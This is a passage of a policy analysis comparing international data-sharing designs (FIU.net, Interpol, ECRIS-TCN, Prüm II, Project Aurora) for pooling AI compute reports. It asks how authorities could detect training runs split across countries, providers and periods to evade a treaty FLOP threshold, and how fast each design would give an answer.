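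| Cross-border dissemination | Selected key data go to another country with a link to the case | The authority sends the customer's name, total FLOP and period, but not the site or purpose |
| ma3tch | A filter shows which other FIUs have the same person or company | A filter of reported customers shows which other authorities have the same customer |

In the four-country example, requests alone would be of little use. Country A's authority has a single report of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no particular reason to contact B, C or D. It could ask every other member about every reported customer, but in a network of fifty authorities that would mean 49 queries per customer.

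Forwarding would work better if every report had to go to the customer's home country. If the developer has its headquarters in Country E, the authority there would receive all four reports and could add them up. But Country E might prefer to protect its own company, and no other authority would have the total. The developer could also buy from each provider through a subsidiary in a different country. The reports would then go to four different countries, unless the rule required sending them to the parent company's home country and every provider had identified the parent correctly.

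With ma3tch, each authority would make a filter of all the customers in its compute reports and send it to the others. Country A's authority would check its own reports against the filters from B, C and D and get three hits.

A hit would reveal more than one in FIU.net does, because a customer appears in the reports only after passing the reporting floor. If the filters cover the same period, Country A's authority would know that the developer had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP in each of the other three countries. Adding the amount in its own report would give a total of at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total is twice as large and above the treaty threshold, but the authority would learn this only by requesting the amounts.

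The codes would also hide less than they do in financial cases, because few companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority could add the names of well-known AI developers to its own data and see which ones produced a hit.

None of FIU.net's three functions adds up amounts held in different countries. Financial investigators mainly want to know which people, companies and payments are connected, while a treaty threshold depends on a total. A compute network would therefore need a rule for which authority calculates the total, such as the one in the customer's home country or the first to get a hit.

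### What a network needs from its members

Members of a network can exchange only the reports they have collected. Each country with many AI chips would need a national authority, a law that makes providers report to it, and permission for the authority to send the information abroad. Membership matters more than it does in FIU.net, because a network without the United States or China would lack a large share of the reports.

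The members would also need a common form from the start. EU governments built the channel before the common format, and FIUs will be adapting their systems to that format until 2028, more than 20 years after the network began. If compute authorities also started without a common form, one might count FLOP by calendar quarter and another over the length of a contract, or they might count operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers differently. A match would then lead to several rounds of questions before anyone could add up the amounts. The form would also have to identify the customer and its parent company the same way everywhere, or the filters would miss matches.

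Sharing should depend as little as possible on an official's judgement. AMLA is only now replacing the vague test of whether a report is relevant to another country. The rule for compute could be much simpler. For example, it could require an authority to add every customer above the reporting floor to its filter within a week of receiving the report. Authorities would also have to update their filters regularly, because an old filter would miss new customers.

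Even a clear rule needs enforcement. Although the Commission can start infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to apply EU law, six countries still did not use the dissemination function in 2018. An international agreement on AI would probably have weaker enforcement and less trust among its members, but its authorities would handle fewer reports and would not have to decide which ones were suspicious.

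The host could help with enforcement by counting messages, without reading the reports. Europol, as host of FIU.net, presented the 2018 figures on disseminations to the FIUs in March 2019. The host of a compute network could publish how many filters, requests and forwarded reports each authority had sent. If a country with thousands of AI chips had sent none for a year, the other members would know to ask why.

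## Interpol's I-24/7 and other designs that mix central and national storage

Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, runs a network and also keeps a large central store of records that its members contribute, whereas the host of FIU.net runs a network but holds none of the reports.

I-24/7 is the communications network that police forces use to message each other and to reach a set of databases that Interpol manages itself. Descriptions often use the name for both the network and the databases, which makes the system sound like a networked exchange. But when a German officer checks a passport over I-24/7, the search goes to a central database rather than to 195 other police forces, and nobody abroad has to do anything for the officer to get an answer. Countries supply the records voluntarily and keep extensive rights over them.

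Each country has a National Central Bureau, the police office that deals with Interpol. Under the data-processing rules of Interpol (2024), a bureau can share information in three ways:

- A message goes only to the countries the bureau chooses. Interpol may not copy it into a database without the sender's consent, and its staff may not read it without permission unless they are looking into a possible breach of the rules.
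- A diffusion also goes directly to chosen countries, but Interpol's database records it at the same time.
- A notice goes to all members. Interpol's headquarters staff, the General Secretariat, check it and publish it on the bureau's behalf.

Interpol's messaging system dates from 2003. The *Annual Report 2023* includes plans to replace it with NEXUS, which uses structured messages. FIU.net's users are also moving to structured messages, using AMLA's templates.

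### Size and traffic

In 2023 Interpol had 19 databases with 143 million records. Users searched them 7.4 billion times and got 1.4 million matches. For the following year, Interpol's *Rapport annuel de 2024* reports 151.8 million records, 8.1 billion searches and 1.86 million matches, or about one match for every 4,350 searches.

Routine checks account for much of the traffic. Interpol's fact sheet *Database* (2023) explains that a border guard can search a national database and an Interpol database with a single query. During the 2024 Asian Cup football tournament in Qatar, officers ran about 1.2 million searches of the travel and identity documents database and got 43 matches.

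The largest database, which covers lost and stolen travel documents, holds 133 million records but produced only about 272,000 matches in 2024. The much smaller database of wanted and missing people and other individuals produced 1.3 million matches from about 226,000 records. The annual figures do not show how many matches were correct or led to an arrest.

A compute registry would receive at most about 25,000 reports a year worldwide, the upper limit calculated for a compute equivalent of FIU.net. That is a small fraction of what Interpol stores, so volume is not a reason to avoid keeping compute reports in one place.

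### Who may enter, correct, restrict and delete a record

A National Central Bureau enters its records directly and can update or delete them at any time. It can also give other national bodies, such as the border police, permission to do so. The General Secretariat enters records itself only in limited cases, for example on behalf of a source that has no direct access. Each record must show where it came from, why it is there, how confidential it is, how long Interpol may keep it and who may not see it.

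Interpol presumes that a record is accurate when a bureau enters it. If the General Secretariat later has doubts, it must consult the bureau before it can correct or delete the record. Another country that finds a mistake cannot correct it and must tell the bureau that entered the record, which must investigate promptly. Police who want to arrest someone based on a record must check with that bureau that it is still accurate, although they may make the arrest first if their national law allows it.

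The system automatically deletes a record at the end of its retention period unless the bureau asks to keep it. The General Secretariat reminds the bureau at least six months before the period ends.

The strongest national right is to restrict access. A bureau can block another country from all of its records, or only from the record of a particular person or object. The restriction is confidential. If a search matches a blocked record, the General Secretariat may pass the search on to the bureau that imposed the block, which can decide whether to respond.

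The General Secretariat can lift a restriction without the explicit consent of the national bureau that set it only if the data have become public or there is a real and imminent threat to people or property. In an emergency, it gives the bureau a deadline to respond. If the bureau doesn't reply in time, it is taken to have consented, but if it expressly objects, the restriction stays. These rules don't apply to notices, because a bureau that requests one must let the police of every member country see it.

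When a country sets up a new bureau or an international organisation gets access, existing bureaus can also withhold their records from the newcomer within 45 days. Interpol's General Assembly, in which the member countries vote, must approve an agreement with any organisation that wants access. On December 2 it approved one with the European Union that, according to Interpol (2026), sets strict conditions on access to information and its use.

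When a bureau breaks the rules, the General Secretariat can correct its entries, supervise its work for up to three months or suspend individual users. A long-term ban on entering or searching records needs a decision by the Executive Committee, a small body of delegates from member countries.

### Compute reports under Interpol's rules

Suppose the four countries in the example filed their compute reports in a central store with these rules, and Country C blocked the others from seeing its report. Country A's authority would add the reports from B and D to its own and get a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run would look legal.

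The agency's staff could get a different answer. Interpol's restrictions apply to other countries' bureaus and to outside organisations, but the General Secretariat still stores the blocked records. If a compute agreement let its agency use blocked reports for this one purpose, the staff could add up all four reports and find the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They could then announce that the customer was over the threshold without showing anyone Country C's report.

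Two of Interpol's other rules would do more damage in a compute agreement. Contributions are voluntary, so Country C could choose not to file a report. Countries can also delete their own records, so it could file a report and delete it as soon as the run ended. Interpol logs who enters, consults and deletes records, and an agency with a similar log would at least know that a report had been deleted. A compute agreement would need to make filing compulsory and set a minimum period before a report could be deleted.

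Interpol can also hold data temporarily for comparison when countries do not want it stored permanently. For a criminal analysis project, the General Secretariat can open a separate file for up to five years, with possible extensions. Only authorised staff and participating countries may use the file, every existing participant must agree before another country joins, and the General Secretariat destroys the file when the project ends. Since a rule change in 2023, the General Secretariat can also take in a large set of unchecked data, store it separately, compare it with existing records and then delete whatever the source does not want kept.

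The second arrangement would suit compute reports better. An analysis project can only start from a suspicion, and no single authority in the example has one. But every authority could submit its full customer list once a month for comparison, and the agency could delete the lists afterwards.

### Misuse by member countries

Interpol's constitution bars it from political, military, religious or racial matters, but some governments have used its channels to pursue critics abroad. Their main tool is the red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a person and detain them until extradition.

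Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used red notices or diffusions in this way. Freedom House named Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan as governments that had broken the ban on political cases, according to Red Notice Monitor, a blog about Interpol. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because Freedom House can count only the cases that come to light.

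Interpol's General Secretariat reviews every red notice before publication. In 2024 Interpol issued 15,548, the highest annual total so far. Red Notice Monitor reports that Interpol's review task force rejected or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions that year, up 54% from 1,598 in 2023. The increase could reflect more abuse, more requests or stricter checks. These figures can't be used to calculate a rejection rate for red notices, because the 2,462 include diffusions and other kinds of notice.

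A diffusion can reach other countries before the task force has reviewed it, so refusing it does not always undo the harm. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* explains that if a diffusion is refused after it has circulated, the General Secretariat informs the recipients and asks them to update their national databases. The Secretariat also alerts all members to deleted red notices every 24 hours, but it has to rely on each country to remove its own copy.

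People who believe that Interpol holds false or improper data about them can apply to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF). The CCF should decide within four months on a request to see the data and within nine months on a request to correct or delete them. Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026) reports that in 2024 the CCF missed these deadlines for 70% of access requests and 30% of deletion requests. Interpol sought more resources for the CCF in 2024 and put them to use in 2025. In July 2026 the CCF's statute was under review, and Interpol invited civil society groups to contribute (Interpol's *Call for contributions from Civil Society to the Committee on the Processing of Data* (2026)).

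Governments could misuse a compute registry in a similar way. A country could file a false report about a competing foreign developer to push that developer's compute total over the treaty threshold and trigger an inspection. An agency that presumed every report was accurate, as Interpol does with ordinary records, would have no defence against this.

Interpol's stricter treatment of notices is a better model. The agency could accept reports as they arrived but check them against billing records before it raised an alert. The workload looks manageable, since Interpol already reviews more than 15,000 red notices a year and only a fraction of compute reports would contribute to an alert. But the appeals process would have to be much faster than the CCF's, because the run in the four-country example lasts 87 days and a developer that waited nine months for a correction could lose the whole project.

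### A central index: ECRIS-TCN

Interpol's rules also allow a simple index. A bureau that deletes a record about a suspect or a convicted person can leave the person's identifying details, the reference number and its own name. Another country that searches for the person then learns which bureau to ask but gets no information about the case.

The EU has designed the European Criminal Records Information System for Third-Country Nationals (ECRIS-TCN) on this principle. It covers the criminal records of people who are not EU citizens.

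The original ECRIS, which began operating in 2012, has no central store. When a French court convicts a Spanish citizen, France sends the details to Spain. Any other member state that wants the person's record only has to ask Spain. But a Brazilian citizen has no home country in the system, so a court looking for earlier convictions would have to ask every member state. A compute network that forwarded reports to the customer's home country would have the same problem with customers based outside the agreement.

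In January 2016 the European Commission proposed to close the gap without a central store. Countries would have exchanged coded filters of convicted non-EU nationals' identity data, much as FIUs do with ma3tch.

The Commission changed its mind in June 2017 and proposed a central system, mainly because of fingerprints, which help identify people whose names and documents are unreliable. Exchanging coded fingerprints between national systems had caused unforeseen technical problems, and the Commission concluded that a central system would be more cost-effective.

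Fingerprints are hard to code because two prints of the same finger are never exactly alike. Software has to compare their features, which ordinary coding hides. A company's registration number is the same every time, so two authorities that code it the same way get the same result. The technical objection to filters in ECRIS-TCN therefore does not apply to compute reports, provided every provider records the same number for the same customer.

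Under the EU's 2019 regulation, the central system holds names, dates of birth, fingerprints and other identity data, along with a code for the country that convicted the person. The offence and the sentence stay in the national criminal record. A hit shows which countries to ask but does not by itself prove a conviction. Getting the details takes a separate request through the original ECRIS.

Countries have less freedom here than in Interpol. They must create an entry for every convicted non-EU national, automatically where possible, and delete it when the national record expires. But only the country that made an entry can change it.

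ECRIS-TCN was still not in operation at the start of 2025, so it is better evidence of what governments will agree to than of how well an index works. It is also a precedent only for a compute index that shows which countries hold reports on a customer, since courts need to know where a person has convictions but don't need to add them up. Governments that accept such an index might still reject one that also held each customer's FLOP.

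### A router that stores no answers: Prüm II

An index requires countries to put at least some identity data in a central system. The EU's 2024 Prüm II regulation avoids even that for police searches of DNA, fingerprints and facial images.

Under the older Prüm rules, which began as a 2005 treaty among seven countries, police forces searched each other's databases over connections between pairs of countries. A full network of 27 countries would need 351 such connections for each type of data. Prüm II replaces them with a central router, so each country needs only one connection. eu-LISA, the EU agency that also runs ECRIS-TCN, is responsible for building and running the router.

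An officer sends a fingerprint to the router, which passes it to the other countries' databases, and each database compares it with its own records. The router collects the results, ranks them by how closely they match and returns them to the officer. It keeps a log of the search but no copy of the fingerprint. Once somebody has confirmed a match, the country that holds the record supplies basic details such as the person's name.

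With a router for compute reports, a national authority would not need to know which countries to ask. Country A's authority would send one query about its customer and receive the amounts from B, C and D. The router could also add the amounts and return only the total, though the Prüm router has no such function. The system would still depend on somebody sending the query and on every national database being connected and complete.

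### Different designs for different data

An agency can use more than one design. Interpol stores police records centrally, but not the messages that countries send each other directly. AMLA likewise combines its planned central database for supervisors with the FIU.net network.

AMLA probably has two designs because different bodies use the information. From 2028 AMLA will directly supervise 40 financial institutions, so its staff will need the inspection results and risk assessments that national supervisors have collected. FIUs will still follow up suspicious payments. Suspicious-transaction reports are also more sensitive than supervisors' files, because they may name people who have done nothing wrong and do not know the reports exist, whereas the companies in supervisors' files know they are under supervision.

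An AI agreement could divide its data similarly. The agency could keep a central list of compute providers, their data centers, their chip capacity and any past violations, because its inspectors would use that list directly. National authorities could keep the reports on individual customers. The agency could still check those reports against chip capacity using only each country's total, without customer names.

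The table compares the four basic designs as applied to compute reports. A router is a variant of the pure network because it changes the path of a query but not where the reports are stored.

| Design | Where the full report sits | Who can search it | Who can block access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full registry | With the international agency | Agency staff, and any governments to which the agreement gives access | The agency, under the agreement's rules; a country can only hold a report back before it reaches the agency |
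| Central store under national control (Interpol's databases) | With the international agency | Agency staff and the national authorities, except for blocked reports | The country that filed the report, against any other country |
| Central index (ECRIS-TCN) | With the national authority | All national authorities can search the index; only the authority that holds the report can search the report itself | The country that holds the report, by refusing the follow-up request |
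| Pure network (FIU.net, or Prüm II with a router) | With the national authority | The authority that holds it; others can send queries or compare filters | The country that holds the report, by refusing a query or leaving the customer out of its filter |

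## Finding a training run spread over several countries

The designs differ most in how easily anyone can add up the compute that one customer has bought in several countries. The sum itself is simple:

T(j) = Σ x(j, p, c)

Customer j's total, T(j), is the sum of x(j, p, c) over all providers and countries, where x(j, p, c) is the number of FLOP that provider p supplied to customer j in country c. If T(j) is above the treaty threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, somebody needs to ask customer j what it was doing. The total is right only if whoever adds the amounts has all of them, they all cover the same period, and every provider identifies the customer in the same way.

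### The sum in the four-country example

In the four-country example, T(j) is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each national authority has a report of only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The designs differ in how much of the total they reveal.

| Design | Information available before any further request | Who can find the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry | Total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The agency's staff |
| Central index with totals | Total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Staff of the body that runs the index |
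| Central index without totals | Four countries hold a report, so the total is at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Any of the four authorities, if it asks the other three for their amounts |
| Network with routine filters | Country A has its own report and three hits, so the total is at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Any of the four authorities, if it asks the other three for their amounts |
| Network with requests only | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Country A | Nobody, unless an authority asks without a particular reason |

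An alert set at exactly 10²⁶ would miss some violations under every design, because a provider that applies the default utilization can understate a customer's compute by a quarter. An alert set at 7.5 × 10²⁵ would allow for this error and would catch the example's run if the reports showed it as 9 × 10²⁵.

### What a network would have to add

A network whose members only answer requests will not find a training run spread over several countries. To find one, the members would have to routinely compare all their large customers or share each customer's total compute use.

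For a routine comparison, the authorities could use filters like those of ma3tch, with each hit automatically triggering a request for the amount. If all four authorities in the example followed up their three hits, they would send 12 requests about one customer. To avoid this, they could agree that only one authority requests the amounts and adds them up, for example the first alphabetically among those with a hit.

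The authorities could also save work by asking only about the biggest customers in their reports. If a customer has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP across four or fewer countries, at least one country must have supplied over 2.5 × 10²⁵. So if every authority asked all the others about each customer above 2.5 × 10²⁵, the network would catch any violation spread over up to four countries. A developer could avoid detection by using 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each of five countries. To cover ten countries, the threshold would have to fall to 10²⁵, which is the reporting floor, so authorities would have to ask about every customer in their reports.

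Sharing totals is more direct. Once a month, each authority could send the others a list of customer numbers and the FLOP each customer had used. In a network of 20 authorities, each of the 20 would then hold the same data as a central index with totals. If the authorities sent their lists only to the network's host, they would have built a central index. A network that reliably finds split runs therefore ends up much like a central index, although each national authority would still keep the details of sites, owners and purposes.

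Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's jobs and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed. The audits would support a possible US rule limiting how many FLOP foreign cloud companies with American chips may supply to certain customers. Because a customer could spread its work over several providers, Avellar and Grunewald expect that providers would also need a platform for sharing information, similar to those that financial institutions use to detect fraud.

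They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated customer could find a way around them. The rating is their own judgement, not the result of a test. Competing cloud companies on a shared platform would also learn about each other's customers, unless they used code numbers in place of names.

### The cost in false matches

Suppose one of the 20 authorities checks 5,000 customer names against the filters of the other 19. If 0.1% of these checks wrongly produce a hit, the authority gets about 95 false hits:

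5,000 × 19 × 0.001 = 95

The error rate is only an illustration, and 5,000 names is a lot for one authority. At two reports per customer, the upper limit of 25,000 compute reports a year allows for at most 12,500 customers worldwide, so this authority would have 40% of them. An authority with 100 customers would get about two false hits.

A small team could deal with 95 false hits, but they might well outnumber the real ones. If ten of the 5,000 customers had also bought compute in three other countries each, there would be 30 genuine hits, and about three in four hits would be false. To clear the false hits, the authority would have to ask foreign colleagues about companies that have no connection with the colleagues' own countries.

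Stricter matching would produce fewer false matches but miss more real ones. In the four-country example, if the authorities fail to recognise the customer in one country, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵. If they fail in two, it falls to 6 × 10²⁵, which is below even the lower alert level.

A central registry is also prone to these errors, because its software has to compare the same customers. Its staff can resolve them more easily, since they can open both reports and compare owners and addresses. Putting a permanent company number in every report would probably prevent more errors than choosing a registry over a network.

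### Evidence from Project Aurora

The closest thing to an experiment comparing central and separate analysis is *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The project tested how well software could find money launderers with data from one bank, one country or several countries.

Real payment data are confidential, so the researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. They added money-laundering schemes lasting up to 14 days. In some schemes, criminals passed money through several layers of accounts. In others, known as smurfing, they split it into amounts too small for banks to have to report, much as an AI developer might split a training run among providers.

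Traditional fixed rules applied inside a single bank found at most 25% of the launderers. The best machine-learning model, which uses data on who pays whom, found about 80% when it could analyse payments across all six countries.

BIS then tested four ways for banks to cooperate while protecting their data. The table shows the results of the best model in each arrangement. The last column compares each model's false alarms with those from fixed rules applied within single banks.

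| Arrangement | Where the payment data go | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, cross-border | One system for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| Hybrid | One system per country; countries train a shared model together | 70% | Over 75% |
| Fully decentralized | Data stay with each bank; banks train a shared model together | Slightly less than the hybrid | 40% |
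| Centralized, national | One system per country | About 60% | Close to 80% |

The central cross-border system did best, but its lead over the hybrid was small. Part of the improvement over the fixed rules' 25% detection rate came from better software, because machine learning more than doubled that rate. The hybrid's results are hard to interpret. BIS writes in its summary that the hybrid found almost twice as many launderers as the fixed rules, but the hybrid's 70% detection rate is nearly three times 25%.

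The differences were larger when BIS looked at whole laundering networks. The central cross-border system could connect accounts in different countries. The two arrangements with national systems found only the parts of a network inside each country, and the fully decentralized one could miss the links between the launderers it found. Missing such links matters more for compute, because an authority must link the four purchases to calculate their total.

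The decentralized arrangement also differed from FIU.net. It used federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The banks learn from each other how to recognize laundering but do not exchange information about particular customers. If compute authorities cooperated this way, each would still know only about the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP reported to it. Aurora did not test a network in which members send each other queries or filters.

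We can learn little about compute from the percentages for other reasons too. Every payment record names a sender and a recipient, so pooled payment data contain the links between accounts. A developer's purchases from four cloud companies are linked only by the developer's identity, so pooling the reports would help less if the developer used four names. The artificial data also had no missing fields, used the same format in every country and were generated on the assumption that launderers would not change their methods.

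BIS recognises that data quality would be a problem in practice and suggests wider use of the legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies. Compute reports could use these codes to identify the customer and its parent company.

The project's experience with encryption may be more useful. BIS first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. The encrypted payment data were too large to process even with 70 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers encrypted only personal details such as account numbers and added random noise to the payment data. There would be far fewer compute reports than payments, and the main calculation is addition, so encrypting the reports in full might be practical. Adding random noise would be a poor choice because it could easily hide the 20% by which the run in the example exceeds the threshold.

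BIS also mentions, but did not test, secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Four authorities could in principle use it to learn that a customer's total had passed 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing the amount reported to each.

BIS called for trials with real data, run alongside existing methods. In July 2025, its *Project Aurora* page listed a second phase as ongoing, with a series of real-world tests planned. BIS invited organisations to submit case studies that summer and scheduled a workshop in Stockholm for October. The page gives no results from this phase. In another project, BIS has explored how to find financial crime in retail payment systems using as little data as possible.

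### How practical it is to split a run

A developer can split a training run over time or between places. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes splitting over time as the simplest method. The developer trains the model for a while with one provider, then moves the partly trained model to the next, with hardly any change to the training itself.

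Splitting a training run between places is harder because the sites have to work on the same model at once. Each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods often need about 500 times less communication between sites. OpenAI has already used several data centers to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. One reason to do this is that it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

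Startups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. The sites training one of them, INTELLECT-1, combined their changes to the model only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think authorities might recognise a split run from how much data the sites exchange and which internet addresses they contact. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and a developer could exchange data even less often to hide the pattern. They are unsure how likely developers are to try any of this.

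*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed cost estimates. It considers a developer trying to evade the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, who, like Rahman, work at MIRI. The developer has about two years and owns many small sites with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. Each site has no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so none of them has to be registered.

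In Rahman's simulation, exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in that agreement, takes two such sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ takes 34 sites and $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The small sites also have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The largest run would produce a model only about as good as one trained in a single data center with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

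These figures are uncertain, especially the last. The largest real run with this family of methods used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data.

The developer in the four-country example would probably have a much easier time. In most of Rahman's scenarios, the main loss comes from combining many copies of the model that have drifted apart. With 34 sites, the computing is only 37% as useful as it would be in one place, compared with 80% for two sites. Four data centers with 10,000 chips each would need far fewer copies than thousands of small sites, and would have faster connections. In the simulation, the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP costs $12.9 million with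 connections of 1 gigabit per second, less than half as much as with 100 megabits per second.

Inefficient training would help the authorities, because providers report all the FLOP their chips perform, including those that contribute little to the model. At 37% efficiency, a developer that wanted the benefit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to buy about 2.7 × 10²⁶, and the larger total would be easier to notice.

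The developer Rahman describes buys nothing from cloud companies, so its sites would appear in compute reports only if the agreement required small owners like it to report on themselves. Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and lowering the limits for unregistered hardware. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not work, because the developer could disguise its traffic patterns and route the traffic through other servers.

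### Splits that stay below the reporting floor

Suppose the developer in the example uses 15 providers instead of four and buys 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each. The total is still 1.2 × 10²⁶, but every share is below the reporting floor of 10²⁵. No provider files a report, so the developer would not appear in a registry, an index or a network.

Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detecting split runs partly because they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models. Nine providers that each stayed below the floor would supply less than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, not enough to exceed the treaty threshold. But a developer that splits a run does not need providers that large. A share of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2,700 chips for 87 days, which many smaller companies could probably supply.

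Even nine providers would be enough if the developer let some of its compute appear in the reports. It could buy just under the alert level from one provider and just under the reporting floor from each of the others. The most it could use without raising an alert is roughly:

alert level + (number of providers − 1) × reporting floor

With an alert at 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer using nine providers could use up to 1.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP unnoticed, which is 55% above the treaty threshold. Lowering the reporting floor to 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce this to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would need more than 25 providers to exceed the threshold unnoticed. The lower floor would also raise the maximum number of reports from 25,000 to about 250,000 a year.

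The counting period can create the same problem. If each provider's count restarts every six months, a developer willing to train for 18 months can stay under the floor with the same provider in all three periods. Four providers that each supplied 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP per period would supply 1.08 × 10²⁶ in total without filing a report. A rolling count over the previous 18 months would catch this.

Seferis and Fist chose 18 months as the longest that a developer would reasonably spend on training, although a typical run takes about 100 days. If a developer trains for too long, competitors with newer chips and methods overtake it. Rahman estimates this limit from how fast hardware and software improve and spending grows. At today's rates, it is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that greatly slowed AI progress, it would be about two years, because the developer would have less to lose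 from a long run. The more an agreement slows progress, the longer authorities would have to keep counting a developer's compute.

### Customers that nobody can link

Front companies would hide the developer's total compute under every design. If the developer bought through four companies with different directors and addresses, even a central registry would list four unrelated customers.

Someone would have to discover that the same people control all four. Avellar and Grunewald suggest automated services that search company records for hidden owners, but note that these can miss sophisticated customers if the records are incomplete or out of date. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit issued a final rule in August that ended the requirement for US companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately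 own or control them. An authority that doubted a US customer's answer would have to check it some other way.

A central registry might offer a small advantage here. Its staff could search all the reports for new customers that started and finished on the same days and used the same type of chip. Members of a network could not do this with filters of customer names. But a match would be weak evidence, and the developer could avoid one by staggering the dates, especially if it split the run over time.

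Some runs may have no single customer. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised training" for projects in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in overall control. No project had fully achieved this by mid-2025, but some startups had stated it as a goal. Every contributor could truthfully report a small amount, and adding up each contributor's reports would still give a small total.

### Large totals that are not one run

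A compute total above the treaty threshold does not prove a violation. The customer may have trained several smaller models or run a finished model for its users.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to settle the question. A data center keeps a record of its chips' work, and a verifier checks the record, for example by rerunning some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

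In the four-country example, suppose the developer can prove that 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP went into answering users' questions. That leaves 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the work of answering questions was spread evenly, each national authority could confirm only 10²⁵ of it from its own provider's records, so somebody would have to combine the countries' explanations as well as their compute totals. Re-running the jobs would also be difficult, because it would require a data center that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve.

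The customer may also disguise its training as other work. Ansari notes that software recognises training less accurately when the work is spread over several providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) criticises Seferis and Fist more directly, arguing that their method fails if customers can hide training from the individual cloud companies. An authority could still add up FLOP, because providers can count chip-hours without knowing what the chips are doing. But disguised training would make it much harder to tell which customers above the threshold had trained a forbidden model.

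## How fast each design gives an answer

A correct total is of limited use if it arrives after the developer has finished training. The time between a customer's computing and an answer that officials can act on has five parts:

Delay = wait for the next report + filing and checking + search + human reply + permission to use the answer

A central registry can calculate the total without waiting for a person to reply, while most kinds of network cannot. How much this matters depends mainly on how often providers report.

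### Filing and searching

If providers report every six months, their figures are already three months old on average when the reporting period ends, compared with three and a half days if they report weekly.

Nobody has measured how long it would take to file and check compute reports. A provider that already bills by the chip-hour could probably produce a report within days. National authorities could add weeks if they had to forward the reports to an agency. EU customs offices, for example, have 15 working days to send declarations of large amounts of cash to their country's financial intelligence unit, according to the European Commission's 2019 review.

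For the same review, the Commission asked FIUs whether banks should send all their reports of suspicious transactions to a single EU contact point. The FIUs opposed this, partly because they expected language barriers and delays, especially in urgent cases such as freezing money. This objection is weaker for compute reports, which consist mostly of numbers, dates and company names.

The search itself takes almost no time. Interpol reports a response time of 0.5 seconds for its databases in 2023. A compute registry, with far fewer records, could probably match that. But the half second does not include the time a country took to enter its records.

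### How long people take to reply

In a network, an authority that finds a match still has to ask another country for the amount. The Commission's 2019 review has the best figures on how long such replies take. Five countries' FIUs said they answered requests within a week on average, and five said they took a month. The vast majority replied within a month, as the Egmont Group recommends. Replies tended to take longer when an FIU had to get the information from a bank or another authority.

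The Commission thought this was too slow. Police forces in the EU had three days to answer certain requests from each other, and another EU law set a limit of one week. The Commission had already proposed binding deadlines for FIUs, but the law the EU adopted in June 2019 left them out.

The deadlines came five years later, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which revises the EU's rules against money laundering. An FIU must reply within five working days of receiving a request, or ten in exceptional, justified cases. In urgent cases it has one working day, which it can extend to three. These limits apply only if the FIU already has the information or can look it up directly in a database, so there is no fixed deadline if it has to ask a bank.

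It is too early to know whether FIUs can meet these deadlines, because member states do not have to apply them yet. The directive entered into force on July 9, 2024, but member states have until July 10, 2027 to put this part of it into national law, according to Eurlexa (2024), a website on EU legislation.

If a compute agreement copied these rules, the five-day limit would cover a request for a customer's total, because the national authority would already have the report. It would not cover a question about what the customer had trained, because the authority would have to ask the provider.

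### Permission to use an answer

An authority that receives an answer may need consent before it can act on it. Under the 2024 directive, an FIU generally needs the sending FIU's consent before passing the information to another authority or using it for a new purpose. AMLA found that repeatedly asking for consent case by case causes delays, but it gives no figures.

AMLA's draft templates would reduce the number of these requests in two ways. General consent would be the default, so the receiving FIU could pass the information to any competent authority in its own country unless the sender restricted this. An FIU could also name, in its original request, the authority it wanted to inform, and a reply that did not object would count as consent. AMLA acknowledges that general consent is less secure by default, but prefers it because it is faster.

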